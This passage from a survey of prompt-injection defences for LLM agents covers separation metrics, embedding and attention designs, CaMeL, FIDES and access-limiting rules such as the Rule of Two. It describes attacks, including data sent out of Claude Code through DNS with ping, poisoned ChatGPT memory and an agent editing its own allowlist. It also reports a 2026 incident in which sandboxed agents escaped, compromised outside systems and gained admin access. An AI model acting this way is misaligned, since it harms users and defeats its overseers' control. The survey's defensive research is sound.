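To measure how often this happens, they place an extra instruction, which they call a probe (unrelated to the classifiers above), once in the instruction part of the input and once in the data part. In one example the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is a word that would hardly appear in a judgement of sentiment. Its presence in the output is therefore good evidence that the model answered the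 question. Zverev and colleagues call such a word a witness and define the score as:

separation = Σ 1[*w* ∈ *y*<sub>I</sub> and *w* ∉ *y*<sub>D</sub>] / Σ 1[*w* ∈ *y*<sub>I</sub>]

- *w* is the witness for a given test case.
- *y*<sub>I</sub> is the model's output with the probe in the instructions, and *y*<sub>D</sub> is its output with the probe in the data.
- 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all test cases.

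Suppose the witness appears in 80 of 100 cases when the probe is among the instructions, and in 20 of those 80 it also appears when the probe is in the data. The score is 60/80, or 75%. A model that just joined the instructions and data would receive the same text both times and score close to zero.

The score doesn't measure how often the model follows the probe when it is in the instructions. If another model produced the witness in only 10 of the 100 cases with the probe in the instructions, and never with the probe in the data, it would score 100%. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report utility, the share of all cases in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. Utility would be 80% for the first model and 10% for the second.

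No model tested on the 9,160 cases separated instructions from data well. Better prompts and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) either helped little or made the models less useful. Because the probes are harmless, undisguised questions in a single exchange, a low score shows a serious flaw, but even a high score is only weak evidence of security.

### Marking every token

A token's embedding is its vector before any layer has revised it. In a standard model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so later layers must distinguish the two uses from context.

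In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a second vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's source. The model learns four of these vectors, one each for system text, user text, data and its own output. If the embedding of "send" were (3, 1) and the vector for data were (0.5, −0.2), the model would receive (3.5, 0.8) whenever the word came from a document. Because every token is marked, the signal does not weaken over a long document as a marker at the start might.

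When Wu and colleagues tried 17 attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that had seen no attacks in training, the added vectors helped only if reserved tokens marked the parts of the prompt. The vectors then cut the attack success rate from 75% to 49%, whereas with ordinary text as the markers, the rate was about 75% with or without them. In a separate test, another language model kept revising its attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on conflicting instructions. Those attacks succeeded 35% of the time without the vectors and 30% with them. Wu and colleagues concede that robustness against adaptive attacks is limited.

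Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of each data token instead of adding something to it. The software takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

Rotating the vector (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). Its length is still √10, and the two vectors are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A longer embedding is rotated pair by pair, so (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The rotation adds no parameters and preserves all lengths and angles among the data tokens, so the model can still use what it learned about the words of an email. The application decides which tokens to rotate, and a forged marker inside the document cannot change that.

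Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks. They compared them with standard models that had the same training and used reserved tokens to mark instructions and data. The separation score rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in utility for most models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. One of the older Llama models became slightly easier to attack on the second set.

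Two further experiments partly explain the gain. With either rotation or Wu and colleagues' added vectors, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the added vectors lost most of this advantage, while the rotated tokens remained easier to identify. In the second experiment, Zverev and colleagues left the injected instructions unrotated but rotated the rest of the data. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was affecting its behaviour.

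These results all came from single exchanges without tools. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can work as an agent. The model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed about 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Three of ASIDE's authors took part in the study, so a hostile or careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failure.

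### Typed attention

Marking a token does not guarantee that the model will act on the mark. *Typed attention* also uses the mark to limit how much one token can affect another.

Attention is the step in which a model brings information from earlier tokens into the vector it is working on. Each layer contains many attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. In a standard model the score depends on the content of the two tokens and their positions. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a term for their sources:

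score(*i*, *j*) = *q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d* + *B*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>)

- *q*<sub>i</sub> and *k*<sub>j</sub> are vectors that the head computes from tokens *i* and *j*, and their product is large when the contents match.
- *d* is the length of those vectors.
- *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>j</sub> are the source labels, which can be the operator, the model itself, the user or an untrusted source.
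- *B* is a table with one learned number for each pair of labels.

Because the conversion from scores to weights is exponential, adding −3 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 0.05 before the head rescales the weights. Two tokens with equal scores would each receive half the attention, but applying this penalty to the untrusted one reduces its share to about 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters this way. On the Llama model, the automated GCG search succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% on the undefended version. They then switched off the table *B* in the finished models but left the source labels in the embeddings. On Llama, attack success rose to between 68% and 90%, far above the undefended model's rates. This shows that supplying labels does not ensure that a model enforces them, though labels alone might still work in models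 that have not learned to depend on *B*. *LTBD* (2026) also starts from the premise that structural separation does not by itself make a model respect the boundary, but it learns embeddings for four boundary markers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The low attack rates also have a less encouraging explanation, which is how Zhang and colleagues labelled their training examples of attacks. The surrounding document carried a trusted label, and only the injected sentence carried the untrusted one. An application can label a whole web page as untrusted, but it can't identify the injected sentence. If it could, it would delete the sentence instead of labelling it. With the whole page labelled untrusted, the model would also suppress the useful parts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the meeting notes example, the assistant might never find the address.

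Shilov and colleagues avoid some of this by letting each head learn its own limit. A head that helps the model follow instructions can lose access to untrusted text while another still uses it for facts. For each pair of labels, a head has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of the affected tokens before rescaling. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, this means training only 46,080 numbers. On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B with a single limit for all heads had 50.8% utility when the limit was strict enough to hold attack success to 1.5%. With separate gates, it had 59.6% utility and 1.1% attack success.

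They used the same training examples as SecAlign, so the comparison between changing the architecture and changing the model's general behaviour is unusually direct. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections against each target, then recorded the best result that any of these attackers achieved on 100 new goals.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
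|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest trained attacker, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Strongest trained attacker, Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Exam accuracy with five worked examples, Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDyn utility without attacks, Llama 3.3 70B | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

The third row supports the case for a narrow change. SecAlign's model often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question, apparently because it had learned a shortcut from its training data. The gates learned from the same data but did not develop this fault. In the same kind of test, the strongest attacker succeeded 36% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, so GPT-OSS-20B with gates resisted these particular attacks better.

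The 10% and 1% figures probably overstate the strength of the defence. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. The attacker that did best against the gates had trained against SecAlign. A more patient attacker might start with an easier target and move on to harder ones.

An attacker with the model's weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol refine an existing automated attack over 50 rounds to target their own defence. The resulting attack still reached a 50% success rate, although it needed about three times as much computation as it did against SecAlign or the undefended model. That increase is useful, but it is much weaker protection than the no-execute bit, which a program cannot override however cleverly it is worded.

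Because the gates make a model pay less attention to hostile text, they also make it less able to warn its user about that text. In a test that asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injections, it flagged 11% of the injections without the gates and 3% with them.

A stricter design would use a separate encoder, a network that reads the untrusted text and passes only summary vectors to the model that acts. An injected command could not reach the acting model as words, but the vectors would still have to convey what the document means, including any request in it. Developers would again have to train the acting model not to carry out that request.

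### Who supplies the labels

All these designs assume that the labels are correct. Labelling is easy for an email client, where every message is data, but harder for a web page that mixes a site's own buttons with comments from strangers. For one of their tests, Shilov and colleagues labelled users' posts as untrusted and the parts of the interface that users couldn't edit as trusted. A browser agent visiting an unfamiliar site has nobody to label the page for it.

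Labels can also get lost. Many assistants search a store of documents that other software has already split into pieces and indexed, and each piece must keep a record of its origin through those steps. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list this kind of retrieval among the field's open problems. The model's own output can also be mislabeled. Shilov and colleagues normally put it in the trusted channel, so if an agent copies an injected instruction from untrusted input into its working notes, the copy is marked as trusted.

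Even correct labels don't determine what the agent should do. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the instructions on the program's web page, and strict separation would forbid that. This may partly explain why the Llama model's utility fell so far on AgentDyn, which includes such tasks. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the gates did about as well on AgentDyn as SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues present their gates as one component of a broader defence, for cases where the outside text is meant only as data. Some theorists doubt that a general line between instructions and data exists.

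These design studies tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it is also unknown how the designs perform at larger scale. In each study, the researchers retrofitted the change to a model that had already learned to treat all tokens alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest building source labels in from the first step of training, but they lacked the computing power to try it. A company that trains its own large models could run that experiment, which would test the architectural view more fairly than any retrofit.

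Even a model built this way would miss the altered address in the meeting notes, because stopping that email requires checking where the budget is about to be sent.

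## The view that software outside the model must enforce the rules

Ordinary software can check where a file, such as a budget, is about to be sent, and some security researchers want such checks to be the main defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states their position, treating the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that the user has downloaded. The operating system lets the program open certain files and refuses requests for others, without trying to establish that the program is well behaved.

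The position paper accepts that training makes attacks less common, but argues that it cannot be the only barrier. Attackers kept defeating the defences that researchers built into image classifiers, and have since done the same to language models without much more effort. A check outside the model also applies whatever the cause of a bad request. The model might try to email the salary file because of an injected instruction, a mistake or a goal it picked up in training, and the same check would refuse in every case. By this standard, security holds if software blocks the harmful action, even when an injection has fooled the model.

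The checks belong at what the paper calls the action boundary, the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. Security then depends on the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly. It includes the operating system, the policy, the reference monitor that applies the policy, and the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. The model and most tools are outside this set. Because the model might attack the monitor itself, the monitor has to withstand malicious requests, just as an operating system has to withstand a hostile program.

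### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper draws on five established principles of computer security:

- **Least privilege:** a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Sending the budget requires the notes and the budget, so the agent should be unable to open the salary file.
- **Complete mediation:** the monitor checks every request, and no route goes around it.
- **Secure information flow:** rules still apply to data after the agent has read it. Permission to read the budget is not permission to send it anywhere.
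- **Tamper resistance:** the agent cannot alter the policy or the software that enforces it.
- **The human weak link:** the design allows for people who misread a permission prompt or set up a policy badly.

It then applies these principles to eleven published attacks. One targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker hides an instruction in a code file that Claude Code reads while working on the project. Following the instruction, the agent opens a local settings file that contains secrets such as API keys, which programs use as passwords to each other's services. It then uses the `ping` command to send them to the attacker. Claude Code asked the developer's permission before running many commands that could contact an unknown server, but not before running `ping`, because `ping` only tests whether a machine is reachable. To find the machine, `ping` first looks up its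 name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. The agent includes the stolen data in the name, and the lookup delivers it to a directory server that the attacker controls.

The paper attributes this to a lack of least privilege, since few tasks need every command with any possible argument, and to a failure of information flow, since the contents of a secret file reached an unknown domain. A list of safe commands works only if its author anticipates every command that can send data out, and here `ping` was overlooked. The information-flow diagnosis suggests a more durable fix, a rule that nothing derived from the settings file may leave the machine. That rule would cover any command, provided the monitor can detect DNS lookups as well as ordinary traffic.

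In another attack, a hostile document could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then leaked all the user's later conversations by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings, so an injection could add commands to the list of those allowed to run without approval. By the paper's count, information flow failed in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human link in two each.

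These attacks are not a representative sample. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, published ten of the eleven, and his site, Embrace The Red, is among the paper's listed affiliations. The classification also takes some judgement. The paper's discussion lists a lack of least privilege as a cause of the ChatGPT attack, but its summary table does not. The analysis shows that familiar principles can explain a varied set of attacks, but not what share of future attacks they would prevent. According to the paper, fully fixing most of the eleven would require solving an open problem, such as working out which permissions a task needs from a request in plain English.

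Critics object that a capable enough model will escape any sandbox, and an incident at OpenAI in 2026 gave them some evidence. During internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and to send requests to the wider internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation, since the sandboxes blocked direct connections but nothing stopped unauthorised requests that the package service made on the agents' behalf. If that diagnosis is right, containment is possible in principle, but engineers have to find every such service before the agents do.

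### One model plans and another reads

A monitor that lets an agent send email doesn't stop it from sending the wrong email. Some designers therefore divide the work between two models, so that hostile text never reaches the one that chooses the actions. Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never receives untrusted content, which is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes material between them.

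Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores its reply as $VAR2, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model cannot send or delete anything.

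Willison made one exception. The controller may show the quarantined model's output to the privileged model if software can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its protection.

In the meeting notes example, this design stops the theft of the salary file because the privileged model never reads the attacker's instruction and the quarantined model cannot open files. It does not stop the address swap, because the quarantined model extracts whatever address it finds and the controller puts it into the email. An attacker who can only add text can also redirect the email, because the added text can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address even though the colleague's is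 still in the notes.

### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues identified this gap and presented a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which replaces the privileged model's step-by-step requests with a complete program. For the meeting notes, the program would look roughly like this:

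```
notes   = read_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the budget",
                                notes, type = email_address)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to = address, attachment = budget)
```

The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before anything opens the notes. It uses a restricted form of Python, because language models write Python well. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program:

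1. It reads the notes and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
2. It has the quarantined model extract an address, and requires the answer to have the form of an email address. The address inherits the tags of the notes, since it derives from them.
3. It reads the budget, whose tags might allow only the user, the colleague and the finance manager to read it.
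4. Before sending the email, it runs the policy for that tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that use the tags to decide whether an action may go ahead. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

| Part of CaMeL | Added request for the salary file | Swapped address |
|---|---|---|
| Program written before the notes are opened | Stops it, because no line reads the salary file | No effect, because the program uses whatever address comes back |
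| Quarantined model without tools | Stops it from acting on the request | No effect, because it can return the wrong address |
| Tags on every value | Not needed | Record that the address came from an editable file |
| Policy check before sending | A further safeguard | Blocks the email or asks the user |

The colleague's real address would carry the same tags, so the policy needs other information to tell the two addresses apart. Checking against a list of people who may read the budget would let the real address through and block the imitation. Without such a list, the policy can only ask the user, who would have to notice the small difference.

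*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of these parts against attacks that corrupt an agent's data instead of giving it orders. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's division between two models cut the success rate of such attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. The attacks that still succeeded tricked the quarantined model into extracting the wrong values. Adding tags and explicit policies lowered the rate only slightly, to 23.1%. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, reduced it to zero. In an implicit flow, an untrusted value affects a result without being part of it. For example, if the program sends one version of a report when the notes mention a delay and another when they don't, whoever edits the notes can choose which version is sent, even though neither contains any of their text.

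The program that the privileged model writes can also undo the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks turned off, the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for each available tool. This turned the file's contents back into commands, so the file's author could again choose the actions. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

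Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo. Two injections succeeded in their evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, but neither was a clear failure of the design. In one, the agent made a payment as directed by a document, which Debenedetti and colleagues place outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the attack as a success because the attacker's text appeared in the answer.

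Outside tests confirm that CaMeL stops attacks, but they also show a large loss of usefulness. When Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 30.66% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.54% to 29.97%. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model that may write poor programs, so a current model would probably lose less. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that the checks caused utility to collapse in its reruns. Without the checks, 138 of 141 injections in one category of tests succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. The same paper reports that another design, RANDORI, combined near-perfect security with the utility of an undefended agent, so the loss may not be inherent in the approach.

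### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed a related system at Microsoft called FIDES. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time, but attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives something from two sources, FIDES combines their labels:

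(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

- *i*<sub>1</sub> and *i*<sub>2</sub> are the integrity labels, and *i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub> is trusted only if both are trusted.
- *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of permitted readers, and *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub> contains the people who appear in both.

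Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the meeting notes and the budget, then send the summary to a colleague at an address the user types in. The labels change as follows.

| Step | Stored as | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the notes | #notes | Untrusted | User, colleague, attacker |
| 2. Read the budget | #budget | Trusted | User, colleague, finance manager |
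| 3. Have a quarantined model summarise both | #summary | Untrusted | User, colleague |

The summary is untrusted because the notes are. Only the user and the colleague may read it, because nobody else may read both sources. The planning model receives only the names of the three variables, so its context remains trusted.

The agent now asks to send #summary to the colleague. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper from Microsoft, explains that these checks use the labels on the values in the request and on the context that produced it. Here the request comes from a trusted context, the recipient's address comes from the user, and the colleague may read the summary, so FIDES can allow the email. It would refuse to send the summary to an address taken from the notes, because that address would be untrusted. It would also refuse to copy in the finance manager,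 who is not allowed to read the notes. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but that would block this summary.

Once an ordinary agent with the same labels had read the notes, its whole context would be untrusted, and the policy would refuse every later action that required trust. FIDES therefore moves data into a variable only when the data's label is more restrictive than that of the current context. For instance, it can hide the body of an email while leaving a trusted date visible.

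Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The utility figures are for runs without attacks.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace utility | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel utility | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking utility | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack utility | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

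FIDES regained much of the utility that an ordinary agent lost to the policy checks, except in the travel environment. The policy allowed many tools there to run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables limited FIDES. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, utility there rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

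The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues set up the test and counted successes. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they labelled a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks perfectly, which would not be possible with a real mailbox. They also discounted three apparent successes against FIDES after inspecting them by hand. In general, they excluded cases where AgentDojo counted an action that the policy had blocked, where the policy permitted the action, or where the attack changed only the text of an answer. The results show that FIDES enforces its labels, but not how often the labels would be right in everyday use.

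### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. If the planner sees none of the text, it cannot decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues propose restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, which the planner can see. Whoever wrote the emails can influence that answer, but a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

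*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea and tests it on three agents. The quarantined model may pass the acting model numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the developer has checked in advance. It may send several values at once, but the software limits how many, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. It may pass free text only inside a variable that the acting model cannot read.

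The shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for its relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The acting model sees the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

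The agent that repairs software was harder to design. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category, an estimate of the difficulty, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A separate planner, which has no access to the report, uses these to write three possible repair plans. Another quarantined model, which has access to the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.

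| Agent | Utility without the defence | Utility with it | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction hardly limits an agent that needs only numbers or time slots. It is much more limiting in bug repair, where the explanation in the report often matters. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable trial and error to decide which values the bug-fixing agent should pass along.

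An attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false value of a permitted type. A hostile review can mislead it into giving a good product a low score, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues classify this as misinformation, which they do not try to defend against. In the meeting notes example, the developer could limit the quarantined model to the user's existing contacts. That would exclude the imitation address, though an attacker might still get the model to pick the wrong contact.

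Wen and colleagues relax the restriction in their system, AgentSys. A worker model with a separate context window reads each tool result and returns only the fields that the main model specified in advance. Those fields may contain ordinary text, which keeps the agent useful but means hostile text can still reach the main model. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, the system completed 64.36% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. With the separation alone, 2.19% of attacks succeeded. Adding a model that checks the workers' riskier tool calls, and another that removes instructions from suspicious text, lowered the rate to 0.78%.

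### Agents built for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs and to follow one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply it. Two are the dual-model pattern and the program-writing approach that CaMeL uses. The other four are simpler:

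- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service chatbot might only retrieve a link to an order or direct the user to the password settings.
- **Plan then execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers. When an agent collects invoices, for example, a hostile file can do no more than get itself counted as an invoice.
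- **Context minimisation:** the software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. Hostile wording in the prompt then cannot affect the reply.

Fixing the plan in advance does not protect the content of each action. In one example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Text in a calendar entry cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The program-writing design has the same limit in this example.

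A looser way to use a fixed plan is to let an ordinary agent work as usual and check its actions against the plan. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) have an isolated model list the expected actions from the user's request alone, and software blocks any tool that isn't on the list. On the InjecAgent benchmark, this reduced attack success from 72.8% to zero, even though Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey commands in tool results. But when the software also required exactly the expected values, it blocked between 27% and 38% of harmless actions, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek".

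Gong and Deng therefore let a language model judge whether a mismatched value is harmless, which lowered false alarms to 1.49%. This gives up part of the guarantee, because the judge reads the agent's stated reasoning, which an injection may already have influenced. In the meeting notes example, the planner has no way to get the colleague's address in advance, so this judge would decide whether the address is harmless.

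### What is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

These systems offer guarantees about control flow and data flow, whatever the attacker writes. Untrusted text cannot add a tool call that the plan does not already allow, as long as the planner never sees that text and the plan never turns it back into commands. A value cannot reach a tool if the value's labels violate the policy.

Costa and colleagues give the most precise statement for confidentiality. They show that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy:

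if *d*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ≈ *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

- *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are two possible states of all the stored data.
- ≈ means that the two states look identical to someone who can see only the public parts.
- *g* is the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent made.

Suppose the two states differ only in the total of a secret budget. If the agent makes the same calls in both, the public data must look the same afterwards, so no call can have copied the total onto a public web page. But the property allows the agent to make different calls in the two states. If it books a larger room when the total is high, someone who sees the booking learns something about the budget. The property also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover the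 agent's choice of calls, but it would in effect forbid publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything secret.

The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that the policy expresses what the user wants, and that the monitor sees every action and works without errors. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a user copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into their request, the system treats it as the user's own words.

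The guarantee does not cover whether what the agent writes is true. An email can still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the planning model can misunderstand a request even without an attacker. FIDES can prevent a false summary from triggering a payment, but the user may still read the summary and make the payment themselves.

The checks also need actions that software can interpret. Software can read the recipient and the attachment from a request to send an email, but it cannot tell from the position of a click on a screen what the click will do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It limits how the planner can use the reading model and adds redundant checks on what that model reports. It does not attempt to add data-flow policies, so an agent can follow its plan and still enter an attacker's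 address.

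## The view that agents should not be given dangerous combinations of access

A developer can decide in advance what an agent can access, rather than judging each action as it comes. An agent with no access to a salary file cannot send it to anyone, even if it follows an attacker's instructions. People who take this view assume that some injections will succeed, and they try to limit what an attacker gains from them.

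CaMeL and FIDES have a similar aim, but they leave an agent's abilities in place and check how data moves between them. Removing an ability is cruder, but it needs no labels or special interpreter, and ordinary users can do it themselves by choosing which tools to connect.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one system:

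- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data out.

An attacker needs all three kinds of access to steal the salary file. The notes bring in the attacker's text, the file contains the private data, and the email tool can send that data out. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a very similar demonstration on ChatGPT. The researcher Michael Bargury shared a document with a test victim's Google Drive and hid instructions in it in tiny white text. When the victim asked for a summary of a meeting, the hidden instructions caused ChatGPT to search the Drive for API keys and put them in the address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the server hosting it.

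Data can therefore leave through almost anything that requests a web address, including a link the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose flaw became known as EchoLeak. The vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers may create a combination that no vendor has checked. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, encourages users to do this. A single MCP tool for the code-sharing site GitHub had all three abilities, since it could read public bug reports, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

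Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only with supervision, such as a person approving its actions. A new session starts with a fresh context window. The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta, which concerns only data theft. Because [C] includes changing things, the rule also covers an injection that makes an agent delete records or pay a false invoice.

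### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C reaches a similar conclusion from an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them for the attacker. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the organisation could not tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

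He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, which would let an agent read a stranger's email and a salary file in the same session, provided it could not send or change anything. Under the stricter principle, an agent that has read the email can no longer open the file, because the stranger couldn't.

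In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued by the Australian Signals Directorate. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one hypothetical case, a company lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

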